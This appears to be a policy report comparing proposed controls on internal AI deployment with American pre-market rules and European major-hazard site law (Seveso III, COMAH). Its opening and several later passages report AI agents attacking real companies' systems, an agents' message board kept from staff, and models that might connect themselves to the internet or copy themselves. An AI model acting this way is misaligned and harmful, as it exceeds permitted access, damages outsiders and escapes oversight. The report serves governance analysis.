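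A model that misbehaves less often could still do more damage when it does. Claude models broke into real companies' systems mostly through weak passwords and other basic flaws, while OpenAI's agents found and combined previously unknown weaknesses. In AISI's test, the worst attempt failed because a maintainer looked carefully at the code, and AISI had no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

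## How other industries control dangerous work before anything is sold

An American company generally needs permission from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to try a new pesticide on 50 acres of farmland, even if it is years away from selling any. OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission to run the tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues looked at American rules in several dangerous industries for precedents that might apply to the internal deployment of AI. They concluded that the government often oversees work on a product before its release. To get a permit, a company must typically show that the planned work is safe, and it may then do only what the permit allows. They did not analyse the rules for drugs. The official texts mostly support their conclusion, although the chemical and pesticide rules give researchers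 more freedom than the paper suggests.

Stix and colleagues selected only cases where use before release was "subject to regulatory oversight", so they were bound to find oversight. Their examples prove that a legislature can regulate dangerous work long before a sale, so doing this for AI would not be unprecedented. The examples can't show whether such rules prevent accidents, whether AI is dangerous enough to need them, or how common they are. Measuring how common they are would require listing technologies that had injured outsiders before any sale and counting how many had rules of this kind.

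The American rules for five industries work as follows:

| Work | Trigger | What the applicant must show | Who decides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens and toxins | Possessing, using or transferring a listed agent | Plans for security, biosafety and incidents, and staff who pass security checks | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), for some agents jointly with the Department of Agriculture | Named agents, activities and location, for up to three years |
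| Nuclear test reactors | Building the reactor, then operating it | Safety analyses and a security plan | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Terms of the licence, with inspections |
| New chemicals, for research | Making the chemical | Nothing in advance | The company itself | Small quantities, solely for research |
| New chemicals, for test marketing | Making the chemical for trial sales | That the trial poses no unreasonable risk | EPA | Quantity, number of people and length of the trial |
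| Pesticides | Field tests above a certain size | A test plan and the results of earlier toxicity tests | EPA | Quantity, sites and participants, normally for one year |
| Drugs | First use in people | A trial plan and enough data to assess the risk | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The trial plan, and no commercial sales |

### Rules on possession and operation

*Select Agents and Toxins* (2026), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits anyone from possessing a listed agent, such as Ebola virus or the plague bacterium, without a certificate of registration. The rule applies to companies, universities and government agencies, whether or not they intend to sell anything. AI rules modeled on it would also cover a government tester like AISI.

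The certificate covers one location, specific agents and specific activities. A laboratory must get approval before changing any of these. Certain experiments need their own approval, including some that would make a pathogen resistant to drugs. HHS or the Department of Agriculture must also approve each person with access, after a security check by the Attorney General. Anyone who could get hold of the agent counts as having access. The equivalent at an AI developer would be anyone able to copy the weights.

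Inspectors can arrive without warning. A laboratory must report a theft or loss immediately, even if it has already recovered the material. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer does not have to report stolen model weights until someone is hurt.

The pathogen rules also stop applying to a product once the FDA or another agency has approved it, provided that people use it as the product law requires and HHS has not ordered otherwise. The strictest controls therefore apply before release, which is roughly the reverse of an AI law whose duties begin at the sale.

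Nuclear rules cover reactors used only for research and testing. Stix and colleagues report that the operator of a test reactor needs a construction permit before building it and an operating licence before running it, with a safety analysis at each stage. They found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates test reactors largely as it regulates commercial ones, so operators that sell no electricity still have the main duties.

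Each operating commercial plant also has two resident inspectors who work on site, whom the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) calls the agency's "essential eyes and ears". The NRC is keeping them while making changes that together cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC (2026) expects security inspections to need about half the resources they used to.

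One of the NRC's reasons was long-term evidence that plants had become safer since the current programme began in 2000, but it was also following an executive order and an act of Congress. A new AI regulator would have no comparable record to justify light inspection. It might well want resident inspectors. An inspector based at OpenAI in late May could have learned about the agents' message board without waiting for a report.

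### Product laws that reach back into research

The laws on drugs, pesticides and new chemicals regulate products, but they also cover some work done before a sale. The FDA must approve a new drug before a company can market it, and the EPA must register a pesticide. But collecting the evidence for approval requires using the product before it is approved. Each law therefore makes exceptions for research, and regulators control research through the conditions they attach to those exceptions.

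The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (2026) exempts laboratory and animal tests of drugs from the application process, but covers giving a drug to a person. The requirement applies to universities as well as drug companies, and to studies that use a drug purely as a research tool. An AI law could likewise be a product law and still cover Sorrel's stronger version, which Sorrel never intends to sell.

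A trial's sponsor must apply to the FDA and can normally start 30 days after the agency receives the application, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2025). The trial can go ahead unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold", for example because participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk. Under a similar rule, Sorrel would have to apply by early December to use its model in January, and the regulator would need enough experts to find any problem within a month.

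Drug trials also grow in stages. The first phase generally involves 20 to 80 people, the second usually no more than several hundred, and the third up to several thousand. The Code of Federal Regulations allows the FDA to intervene at any stage. If the FDA terminates the research, the sponsor must recall or otherwise deal with unused supplies of the drug.

An AI developer could also introduce a model gradually, preferably by adding permissions rather than users. For example, it could let the model launch training runs only after the model has worked safely without that permission. The people most at risk in a drug trial are its participants, who have usually consented, but an AI agent used by a single employee could attack a company that has never heard of the experiment.

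The FDA is trying to shorten the preparations for first trials in people. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) describes a pilot, proposed in June, in which the FDA would review parts of an application as the sponsor finished them. Sponsors would still have to apply, but the delay would be shorter. An AI regulator could copy this approach.

Pesticide rules restrict experiments less. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) presumes that no experimental use permit is needed for laboratory and greenhouse tests, or for field tests on up to 10 acres of land per pest. The tester must not expect any pest-control benefit, and must normally destroy affected food crops or feed them only to experimental animals. Stix and colleagues therefore overstate the rule when they write that testing before marketing cannot begin without a permit.

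The current edition of the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* lists much the same exemptions and notes that the agency can still require a permit for a small test. When the EPA issues a permit, it can allow less pesticide than the company requested. The company must report any adverse effects immediately.

The main duty for new chemicals applies before sale, because a company must notify the EPA before it manufactures a new chemical for commercial purposes. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024) exempts chemicals made "only in small quantities solely for research and development". Under the exemption, a technically qualified person must use the chemical or directly supervise its use. The company must also warn the people working with it about any health risks it has identified, though it need not look for risks if the work stays inside a properly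 run laboratory.

These duties fall on companies doing research for commercial ends. The regulations exclude non-commercial research, although Stix and colleagues' summary applies the duties to it. The EPA does not approve the commercial research in advance. According to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, a company doesn't have to apply for the exemption, but it bears the whole burden of proving that it qualifies. Companies therefore regulate themselves within a legal limit, which gives only weak support to the idea that other industries need permission for their research.

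EPA's *Test Marketing Exemption (TME) for New Chemical Review under TSCA* explains that a company must get the agency's approval before producing a new chemical for test marketing, and must state the maximum quantity it will make. The EPA has 45 days to decide, and the Code of Federal Regulations allows it to impose any restrictions needed to prevent unreasonable risk. The agency watches for companies that apply for test marketing only to get a 45-day review instead of the usual 90-day one.

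Stix and colleagues treat test marketing as a precedent for internal deployment, but test marketing involves outside customers, so it is closer to Anthropic's offer of Mythos 5 to invited organisations.

Legislators could therefore move the late triggers in some AI laws earlier without abandoning product law. For example, Congress could amend a release-approval bill like the MONITOR Act to require an experimental permit for risky internal use. The permit would not have to cover every experiment, just as the EPA's does not cover every greenhouse test.

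### Setting a limit for internal AI use

An AI law with a research exemption would need a way to tell when the exemption ended. Quantity looks like the simplest measure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Premanufacture Notification Exemptions* include one for new chemicals made in amounts of 10,000 kilograms or less a year. The research exemption for chemicals is vaguer. It covers small quantities, which the definition quoted by Stix and colleagues limits to what is "reasonably necessary" for research. Applied to computing power, that definition would hardly restrict a frontier developer, whose research may reasonably need a whole datacentre.

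Kwon and Casper suggest a fixed limit on the computing power used to run a model, which would be firmer. But quantity limits work best when a small amount can do only a little harm. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts anyone who holds no more than 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin, but it exempts no amount of viruses or bacteria. The EPA similarly requires notice before even small field tests of certain genetically altered or non-native microbes, because microbes can reproduce. A thief who steals one copy of a model's weights can make more, and an escaped model might copy itself. A quantity limit would therefore work better against misuse by a single employee than against theft or escape.

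Limiting the exemption by purpose has a different problem, because a law that exempted AI systems used solely for research would exempt automated AI research. The AI Act's exemption raises the same difficulty. The distinction is easier to draw for chemicals, because a company that makes a solvent to study it does not usually use it to invent a better one.

The pesticide rule has a more promising test, which is whether the tester expects to benefit from the product's normal use. Under an AI version, a developer could study a model without a permit but would need one before relying on the model's work. Sorrel would need a permit in January, whether its staff used the model to write code for customers or to design the next model. The test would still require judgement, since studying how well a model does research may produce research the developer can use.

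That test would not have covered OpenAI's cybersecurity exercise, because OpenAI was studying its agents. The exemption would also need a condition about containment, much as the pesticide exemption covers greenhouses. Similarly, Stix and colleagues note that experimental aircraft may not fly outside a designated area or over densely populated places. A developer might lose its exemption if it connected a model to the internet or discovered that the model had connected itself.

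HHS can exclude a weakened strain from the pathogen rules, but the exclusion ends if anyone restores the strain's virulence. An AI regulator could similarly end a model's exemption if the company made a helpful-only version without the safeguards.

Registration for named activities would apply most directly to Sorrel's decision in March. If Sorrel had registered its model for writing code and analysing experiments, it would have needed approval before letting the model launch training runs. The rule should probably focus on permissions like this one and ignore most changes to the model itself, because a regulator that had to approve every daily adjustment would soon approve them without reading them.

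Any of these limits would also need a way to decide which models the law covered. HHS works from a list of organisms already known to be dangerous, but Sorrel's January model would be too new to be on a list. The chemical rules are a better guide because they cover new substances by default and then exempt some. The EU's AI Act does something similar with its presumption of systemic risk.

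## How the law controls major-hazard industrial sites

The American rules on research mostly deal with one substance or one experiment at a time. European law on chemical sites covers all the dangerous substances an operator keeps in one place, and it applies when the quantity is large enough.

The law grew out of accidents in the 1970s. In June 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in eastern England and killed 28 people. Staff had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, which failed and released a cloud of flammable cyclohexane. Two years later a plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding area. Neither plant was selling the substance that escaped. The Flixborough plant used cyclohexane to make an ingredient for nylon, and the dioxin at Seveso was an unwanted by-product.

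The European Community passed its first directive on major-hazard industrial sites in 1982. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, is usually called Seveso III. Britain put most of it into effect through *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) and kept those regulations after leaving the EU.

### Which sites the law covers

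COMAH's duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever controls the running of the site. Before the site is built, the operator is whoever proposes to run it or, if that isn't yet known, the business that commissioned its design and construction. The regulator can therefore hold someone responsible from the planning stage. The operator doesn't have to own the chemicals, so a warehouse company that stores other firms' solvents has the same duties as a manufacturer.

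The site, or "establishment", is the whole location under one operator's control, including pipework, private railway sidings and docks. An operator therefore cannot stay below a threshold by treating each tank as a separate site. But the thresholds apply to each establishment separately, so a company with 40 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) at each of two depots in different towns is below the 50-tonne threshold at both.

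The annex to Seveso III lists 48 named substances, and broader hazard categories, such as flammable gases, for everything else. Most have two thresholds. A site that reaches the lower one is a lower-tier site, and a site that reaches the higher one is an upper-tier site with more duties. COMAH uses the same figures:

| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol, diesel and similar fuels | 2,500 | 25,000 |
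| Methanol | 500 | 5,000 |
| LPG | 50 | 200 |
| Hydrogen | 5 | 50 |
| Phosgene, a toxic gas | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Methyl isocyanate, which escaped at Bhopal in 1984 | None | 0.15 |
| Dioxins, weighted by toxicity | None | 0.001 |

One kilogram of dioxin is therefore enough to make a factory an upper-tier site, while a fuel depot needs 25,000 tonnes.

The relevant quantity is the largest amount likely to be on the site at any one time, not the amount that passes through in a year. Raw materials, by-products and residues count as well as finished products. So do dangerous substances that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control, which is roughly what happened at Seveso. COMAH does not cover military sites, most transport of chemicals, offshore oil and gas, or radiation hazards, several of which have their own laws.

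### Adding substances together

If each substance counted only against its own threshold, an operator could keep 30 tonnes of LPG beside 3 tonnes of hydrogen and have no duties under COMAH. Both gases burn, and both are below their thresholds. Seveso III closes this gap with an aggregation rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance (q) by its threshold (Q) and adds up the results. The law covers the site if

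q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

The operator does the sum with the lower-tier thresholds and then with the upper-tier ones. For 30 tonnes of LPG and 3 tonnes of hydrogen:

- **Lower tier:** 30/50 + 3/5 = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- **Upper tier:** 30/200 + 3/50 = 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21

The lower-tier total is above 1 and the upper-tier total is not, so this is a lower-tier site. If the operator expanded to 120 tonnes of LPG and 25 tonnes of hydrogen, the upper-tier total would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The site would move to the upper tier, even though neither gas alone would reach its upper threshold.

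The operator must work out separate totals for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards. LPG and hydrogen both count towards the physical total. If the site instead had 30 tonnes of LPG and 150 kilograms of phosgene, its totals would be 0.6 for physical hazards and 0.5 for health hazards, and COMAH would not apply.

The rule is crude. It adds the two gases together even if a fire in one could not reach the other. An operator may leave out a substance only if the site holds 2% or less of its threshold and the substance is kept where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. The total also doesn't depend on how carefully the operator works, so a badly run site that scores 0.99 avoids the lower-tier duties that apply to a well-run site at 1.01. General health and safety law still applies to both. Because the rule is so simple, an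 inspector can check the total from tank sizes and stock records, and a company can work out before building whether COMAH will apply.

### What operators must do

Every operator has a general duty to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and to reduce the harm from any that happen. A major accident is an event, such as a major emission, fire or explosion, that results from uncontrolled developments at the site and leads to serious danger to people or the environment, even if nobody is hurt. The operator must also demonstrate to the regulator that it has taken the necessary measures. In Britain the regulator is usually HSE acting jointly with an environment agency.

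The more specific duties depend on the tier:

| | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator before construction, operation and significant changes | Yes | Yes |
| Write a major accident prevention policy | Yes | Yes |
| Run a safety management system | Yes | Yes |
| Send the regulator a safety report | No | Yes |
| Prepare and test an internal emergency plan | No | Yes |
| Help the local authority to write an external emergency plan | No | Yes |
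| Send safety information to people nearby | No | Yes |
| Usual maximum gap between routine site visits | Three years | One year |

The prevention policy is usually a short document in which the operator sets out its aims, its managers' responsibilities, and a commitment to keep improving. A lower-tier operator in Britain has to keep the policy but need not send it to the regulator.

The operator puts the policy into practice through a safety management system. The system covers staffing, training, hazard identification, operating procedures, emergency planning, and checks that all of this works. It also covers "management of change", the control of alterations to the plant. The temporary pipe at Flixborough is the standard example of an alteration made without that control.

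### How safe is safe enough

HSE's guidance page *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* interprets "all measures necessary" to mean that what HSE demands should be proportionate to the hazard. Taken literally, the phrase would have no limit, since the only certain way to prevent an LPG explosion is to keep no LPG. But operators have to limit the consequences of accidents as well as prevent them, so the law must accept that they can't eliminate every risk. They should reduce risks to people until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and use the best available technology for risks to the environment.

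According to HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators*, an operator must compare each risk with the money, time and effort needed to control it. Since a mining case in 1949, British courts have held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if the burden would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose an automatic shut-off valve would cost £60,000 over its lifetime, and the operator values the harm the valve is expected to prevent at £40,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the valve. Under ALARP the operator should probably fit it, because the cost exceeds the benefit but not grossly. If the valve cost £4 million, the operator could refuse to fit it.

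COMAH does not set a ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Operators and inspectors often avoid the calculation by starting from good practice, which SEPA, the Scottish environment regulator, also covers in its guidance on the duty. An operator that lacks a precaution found at most similar sites will struggle to show that the precaution is unreasonable. Both the calculation and the use of good practice depend on experience, such as valve failure records and established practice, which AI developers mostly do not have yet.

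### The safety report

An upper-tier operator must send the regulator a safety report before building the site and again before starting to operate it, though it need not repeat information that is still valid. The report describes the site and its surroundings, including the weather and geology, and gives an inventory of dangerous substances. It sets out possible major accidents in detail, with their probability or the conditions under which they might occur. The operator must also show that it has taken the necessary measures against them, that its equipment is reliable enough, and that its prevention policy is in effect.

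Under COMAH, the operator of a new site in Britain may not start construction or operation until it has received the regulator's conclusions on the report. By contrast, a drug trial may begin after 30 days if the FDA has not responded. COMAH sets no deadline for the regulator's reply, so a company's timetable depends partly on how many qualified staff the regulator has.

The regulator examines the report, tells the operator its conclusions, and must prohibit operation if it finds the precautions seriously deficient. These conclusions are not a licence of the kind that an American test reactor needs. The operator remains legally responsible for the site's safety throughout.

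A safety report is a document whose minimum contents are set by law. It differs from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough in a stated setting. People sometimes use the two terms interchangeably.

If a site has two fuel tanks close together, the operator could cover much of the required content of a safety report by describing the tanks, the possible fires and the sprinklers. To make a safety case, it would have to claim that a fire in one tank would not spread to the other, explain why, and support the explanation with heat calculations and sprinkler tests. Because COMAH requires the operator to "demonstrate" things, a good safety report contains a safety case. A bad one may be several hundred pages of description with hardly any argument.

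The legal terms "safety case" and "safety report" do not reliably show which kind of document is required. British law requires a "safety case" for offshore oil and gas installations, but defines it by the information it must contain, much as COMAH defines a safety report. A more important difference from COMAH is that the offshore regulator must accept the safety case before the installation can operate.

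### Emergency plans

Upper-tier operators must also plan for the failure of their precautions. The internal emergency plan covers events inside the site, including unlikely but very severe ones, such as several tanks burning at once after an explosion. The operator must consult its workforce, the emergency services and the local health authority about the plan.

The local authority writes the external plan, which covers the area outside the site, using information the operator must supply. In Britain, the authority normally has six months to write the plan after receiving that information. The regulator can exempt the authority from writing one if a major accident at the site could not endanger anyone outside it.

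The operator and the local authority must each review and test their plans at least every three years. Both must take reasonable steps to put the plans into effect as soon as a major accident happens, or earlier if an uncontrolled event, such as a runaway chemical reaction, could reasonably be expected to lead to one.

### When the site changes

A safety report describes the site at the time of writing, so the operator must review it at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when near misses or new technical knowledge justify it. A change to the management system can also require a review. For example, an operator that halved its night shift might have to revise its report even if its equipment stayed the same.

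The operator must also review the report before any modification that could have significant consequences for major accident hazards, and send revised parts to the regulator in advance. At a site that opened after COMAH came into force in June 2015, the operator may not make modifications that change the inventory of dangerous substances until it has the regulator's conclusions. COMAH does not expressly require the operator to wait if a modification alters a process but not the inventory.

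The temporary pipe at Flixborough altered the plant but probably not its inventory of hazardous substances, so even today's rules might not have required the operator to wait for the regulator's answer before using it. The rules would have required a review and advance notice, but only if the staff recognised the change as significant, and they treated it as a routine plumbing job. A duty to report significant changes depends on someone inside the company noticing that a change is significant.

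### Neighbours

An accident at one site can set off another next door. The regulator must therefore identify "domino groups" of sites whose closeness and substances could make a major accident more likely or more serious. Operators in a group must exchange information and take account of one another's hazards in their policies, safety reports and emergency plans. They must also cooperate in informing nearby sites that are too small for COMAH to cover.

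Seveso III also requires governments to consider major accidents when they decide where new sites may go, how existing ones may expand and what others may build nearby. The long-term aim is to keep appropriate distances between these sites and homes, public places and major transport routes. HSE's *Introduction to Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH)* explains that in Britain planning law covers this, not COMAH. Northern Ireland has its own version of COMAH, and HSENI's *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations* describes how the safety regulator there advises planners on proposals near hazardous sites. Planning authorities can therefore refuse permission for flats because they would be beside a chemical works.

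The public has a right to some information about every site. The regulator must publish what the site does, its main hazards, how people will be warned of an accident and when inspectors last made a routine visit. An upper-tier operator must also, at least every five years and without being asked, send safety instructions to everyone likely to be in the area an accident could affect, including schools and hospitals. Under Seveso III, the public can ask for the safety report. The operator may ask the regulator to withhold parts of it, for instance for security reasons, but must then supply an edited version.

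### Inspections, accidents and closure

Seveso III normally requires a site visit at least once a year for upper-tier sites and once every three years for lower-tier ones. A regulator can set different intervals if it has systematically assessed the sites' hazards and compliance records. Inspectors do not have to wait for a safety report before visiting, and part of their job is to check that the report matches the site. They must also investigate serious complaints and near misses. They must send the operator their conclusions within four months, and if they find an important breach, they must inspect again within six months.

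In Britain, the regulator charges each operator for the time it spends on that operator's site, according to HSE, so operators pay more for sites that need more attention.

After a major accident, the operator must inform the regulator as soon as practicable, then explain the circumstances, the substances involved, the emergency measures it took and how it will prevent a repeat. EU governments report the more serious accidents to the European Commission, which keeps a shared database of causes and lessons. Because the definition of a major accident requires serious danger rather than actual harm, an operator could have to report a toxic cloud that happened to blow out to sea and injured nobody.

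The regulator's strongest power is to stop a site from operating. The regulator must use it where the operator's measures to prevent or limit major accidents are seriously deficient, and may use it where the operator has not sent a required notification or report on time. A prohibition can apply to one installation, so inspectors can close a single storage area and leave the rest of the site running. Operators can appeal against a prohibition.

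### The same chemicals as products

Product law still applies alongside these site controls. In a 2026 response to a consultation, HSE described Britain's chemicals rules as covering the whole life of a chemical, including manufacture, storage, supply, use and disposal. Several laws provide that coverage, and each applies under different conditions.

The main rules for chemicals on sale cover classification, labelling and packaging (CLP), and Britain and the EU have separate versions. Before placing a hazardous chemical on the market, a supplier must identify its hazards, label it with the right warnings and package it safely. The label is required whether the supplier is selling a one-litre bottle or a full tanker load. COMAH applies according to how much of a hazardous chemical is in one place, whether or not it is for sale.

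Take methanol, which is toxic and highly flammable and has a lower-tier threshold of 500 tonnes. Assume that none of these firms has other dangerous substances on site:

- A wholesaler keeps 300 tonnes and sells it in drums. It must comply with CLP, but COMAH does not apply.
- A manufacturer keeps 600 tonnes that it made itself and will use up in its own processes. COMAH applies, but the manufacturer has no customers to label the methanol for.
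- A third firm keeps 600 tonnes and sells some of it. It has to comply with both laws.

The two laws protect different people. A safety report may protect the people who live beside the works, but it does not help a customer who opens a drum in a workshop. A label helps that customer but would not have helped the workers at Flixborough.

Some product rules for chemicals apply before a sale, so the division is not exact. Under REACH, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year generally has to register it, even if it sells none.

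The site rules also depend on the product rules. Seveso III takes its hazard categories from CLP, so the classification that determines a product's warning label also helps determine which factories are major-hazard sites. If officials reclassify a substance as more toxic, COMAH can start to apply to a factory that holds no more of it than before. The operator then has a year to notify the regulator and write a prevention policy and, if the site is upper-tier, two years to produce a safety report. EU legislators expected that reclassification would sometimes bring in substances that could not realistically cause a major accident, so the directive's recitals provide for the Commission to assess such substances and, where appropriate, propose removing them from the directive's scope.

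## Whether site rules have reduced accidents

Most people who run or inspect major-hazard sites think the rules have made those sites safer. The accident statistics are too weak to confirm or refute this. Better evidence comes from a British survey and from inquiries into particular accidents, but it mostly concerns how operators behave rather than how often accidents happen.

### The European figures

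Governments must report certain accidents to eMARS, the EU's shared accident database, including any that kill someone or cause at least €2 million of damage on the site. The European Commission's 2025 report, *The Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU*, counted 62 major accidents from 2019 to 2022 at about 11,000 sites, or roughly one a year for every 700 sites.

The Commission called these data "evidence that the Seveso III Directive significantly contributes" to keeping major accidents rare. A low accident rate alone can't show that the directive contributed, because nobody knows how many accidents the same sites would have had without it.

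The report also has problems with its numbers. It gives an average of 22 major accidents a year for 2019 to 2022, but the Commission seems to have reached that figure by including 24 near misses and one other event. The 62 major accidents alone average 15.5 a year. But that is probably too low, because governments can take two years to report an accident, and the database had only 6 major accidents for 2022, compared with 24 for 2021. The report also gives two different death tolls for the four years, 40 in its text and 24 in its chart.

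An earlier evaluation for the Commission was more cautious. *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017), by the consultancy Amec Foster Wheeler, counted 421 major accidents from 2000 to 2014. The number per upper-tier site fell between 2005 and 2009 and then rose in 2010, and the consultants could not tell whether there was an overall trend.

In 2021 the European Commission gave a total of 442 for 2000 to 2018. If this total and the consultants' were both right, the EU had only 21 major accidents in the four years from 2015, which is hardly plausible when it had 62 in the next four. The consultants had included reports that governments had not yet confirmed, and the Commission warned that its own latest figures were probably incomplete. The apparent improvement in safety between the two totals was therefore mostly due to delayed reporting.

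### Why the trend is hard to read

Major accidents are so rare that chance can hide the effect of a rule. If they happened independently at a steady average of 15.5 a year, the yearly count would still vary between about 8 and 24 in nearly every year. A new rule that cut the average by a fifth would lower the expected four-year total from 62 to about 50, a drop too small to distinguish confidently from chance. Reported major accidents doubled from 2009 to 2010, according to the Joint Research Centre's *The EU Seveso Directive*.

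A single disaster can also dominate the count of deaths. Explosions at a fireworks depot in Enschede in 2000 and a fertiliser plant in Toulouse in 2001 together killed 53 people, more than the Commission's higher figure for deaths in all accidents from 2019 to 2022. A graph that starts in 2000 is therefore likely to show deaths falling, whether or not the law had any effect.

There are no comparable figures from before the rules. According to Amec Foster Wheeler, the first Seveso directive set up the database, which opened in 1984, but governments did not have to report to it until the second directive in 1996. Technology, the economy and the set of sites the law covers have also changed since then. The number of covered sites in the EU rose by 983 between 2011 and 2014, although the economy barely grew, and the consultants suggested that new hazard classifications or better enforcement might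 be the reason. Adding fairly safe sites to the total would lower the accident rate without preventing any accidents.

Comparing countries does not solve the problem. The consultants compared the EU's record with those of ten other countries, including the United States, China and Japan. They found more reported accidents in the EU than in any of the others, which they attributed to better reporting. The American figures came partly from the US Chemical Safety Board, and companies then had no legal duty to report accidents to it. The consultants concluded that an objective comparison was impossible, but still thought it "highly likely" that the directive had helped to reduce accidents relative to the size of the EU's economy, even though most of the other countries also showed a decline.

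News reports offer another way to compare regions. *Understanding our chemical accident risks* (Wood, 2020) uses the world's media to count 321 chemical incidents with 21 deaths in the EU and its close neighbours in 2020, and 502 incidents with 936 deaths in countries outside the OECD, most of which are poorer. European sites may well be safer, but European newspapers may also report small leaks that would not make the news elsewhere. Richer countries also differ from poorer ones in much more than their safety laws.

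### A British attempt at a comparison

In 1999 an earlier version of COMAH extended the duty to write a full safety report to about 120 more sites, which gave HSE something close to a natural experiment. *COMAH safety report regime* (Thomas, 2003) describes how HSE would compare these sites with sites that already had the duty and with lower-tier sites that still did not, concentrating on those just above and just below the threshold. Those sites should be fairly similar in other ways, so a difference between the groups would be some evidence that the duty had an effect.

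HSE could not judge the rules' effect by counting major accidents, because at the recent EU rate 120 sites would have about one between them every six years. Ordinary injury figures were little better, since many injuries come from slips and falls unrelated to explosions. HSE therefore hired a consultancy to ask operators what they had changed, and also planned to look at dangerous incidents and enforcement action.

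According to HSE's *Safety report regime*, the consultancy sent questionnaires to 303 sites and held 43 interviews. Half the sites replied, including two-thirds of the new entrants. Of the sites that replied, 90% had changed how they dealt with major hazards as a result of COMAH, and 55% said that without it the changes would not have happened or would have taken much longer. Writing the report helped operators find where they needed changes, though it could also delay those changes.

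These are the operators' own accounts, and half of the sites gave none. But the operators replied to the consultancy anonymously and had little reason to praise a law that cost them money. The survey is decent evidence that a duty to write a safety report makes companies take steps they would otherwise put off, but it does not show that those steps prevented accidents.

*Study of the effectiveness of the Seveso II Directive* (Salvi, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2008) is an EU-wide survey that collected 156 questionnaires, about two-thirds of them from industry. Companies, regulators and other groups again thought that sites under the directive were safer than sites outside it, but the survey had even less data on accidents. Only five interviewees commented on the directive's effect on accident rates, and two of them saw no improvement. Several people from industry said that costs and the company's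 image did more for safety than the law did.

### Three disasters under safety rules

Buncefield, an oil depot north of London, was in COMAH's upper tier. On 11 December 2005 petrol overflowed from a tank there and formed a cloud that exploded, injuring 43 people. The tank's gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. A separate switch that should have stopped the filling failed because nobody had fitted the padlock it needed. Staff knew the gauge kept sticking, but an inspector who read only the safety report would not have. The operator's plans also treated a burning pool of fuel as the worst case, because few experts then thought petrol vapour in the open could explode so violently. HSE's *Investigation reports* lists Buncefield together with accidents at the Grangemouth complex in 2000 and the Humber refinery in 2001.

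Since 1992, the US process safety management rule has required companies that hold at least a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals to analyse the hazards and control changes to their plants, but not to send a regulator a safety report. The rule covered BP's refinery at Texas City, where workers restarting a unit in March 2005 overfilled a tower, and the escaping liquid caught fire and exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180. Those killed were in or near temporary offices that stood too close to the unit.

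The Chemical Safety Board found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces the rule, had visited the refinery after earlier deaths but had not prioritized planned inspections of process safety there. BP's managers had been reassured by a falling rate of personal injuries, the measure that HSE had found unhelpful in Britain.

The third case is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft with about thirty years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as a paper exercise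 and left many of the hazards they had identified unresolved.

### The argument over safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the Nimrod's problem comes from the method itself, because someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to notice evidence of safety and explain away the rest. In a 2011 paper she argued that analysts should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe, and start early enough to influence the design.

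Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) concede in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. They cite critics, including Leveson, who say that safety cases create false assurance because a good one is very difficult to write or review. They defend the method because it treats a system as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe, and because spelling out the argument gives other people a chance to find the gaps. They add that older rules required companies to follow set designs but did not push them to examine the safety of the whole system.

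This defence depends on a reviewer with the time and expertise to challenge the argument. The Nimrod's safety case had an outside adviser, QinetiQ, which the Review also criticised. Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones that the people who operate the equipment could understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that writers would start from the dangers.

### Costs, staff and information

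A safety report cost €20,000 to €50,000 on average, according to Salvi and colleagues, and most companies that responded said the work took less than ten person-months. Small firms found this hardest to bear. Operators probably spend more on the equipment they install as a result, but 71% of industry respondents had no estimate of that cost, and 91% had no estimate of the benefits. HSE judged the British regime's value for money "finely balanced". For a company as large as Sorrel, the cost of writing a report would be trivial, and the wait for a regulator's answer would matter much more.

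Regulators do not always keep up with their own duties. The European Commission found that from 2019 to 2022 regulators inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69%, although the directive allows longer gaps for some sites. By 2022, 21% of external emergency plans had gone more than three years without a test. Governments mostly blamed the pandemic, but some also mentioned a lack of staff or money, or said they had not received the information needed for the plans.

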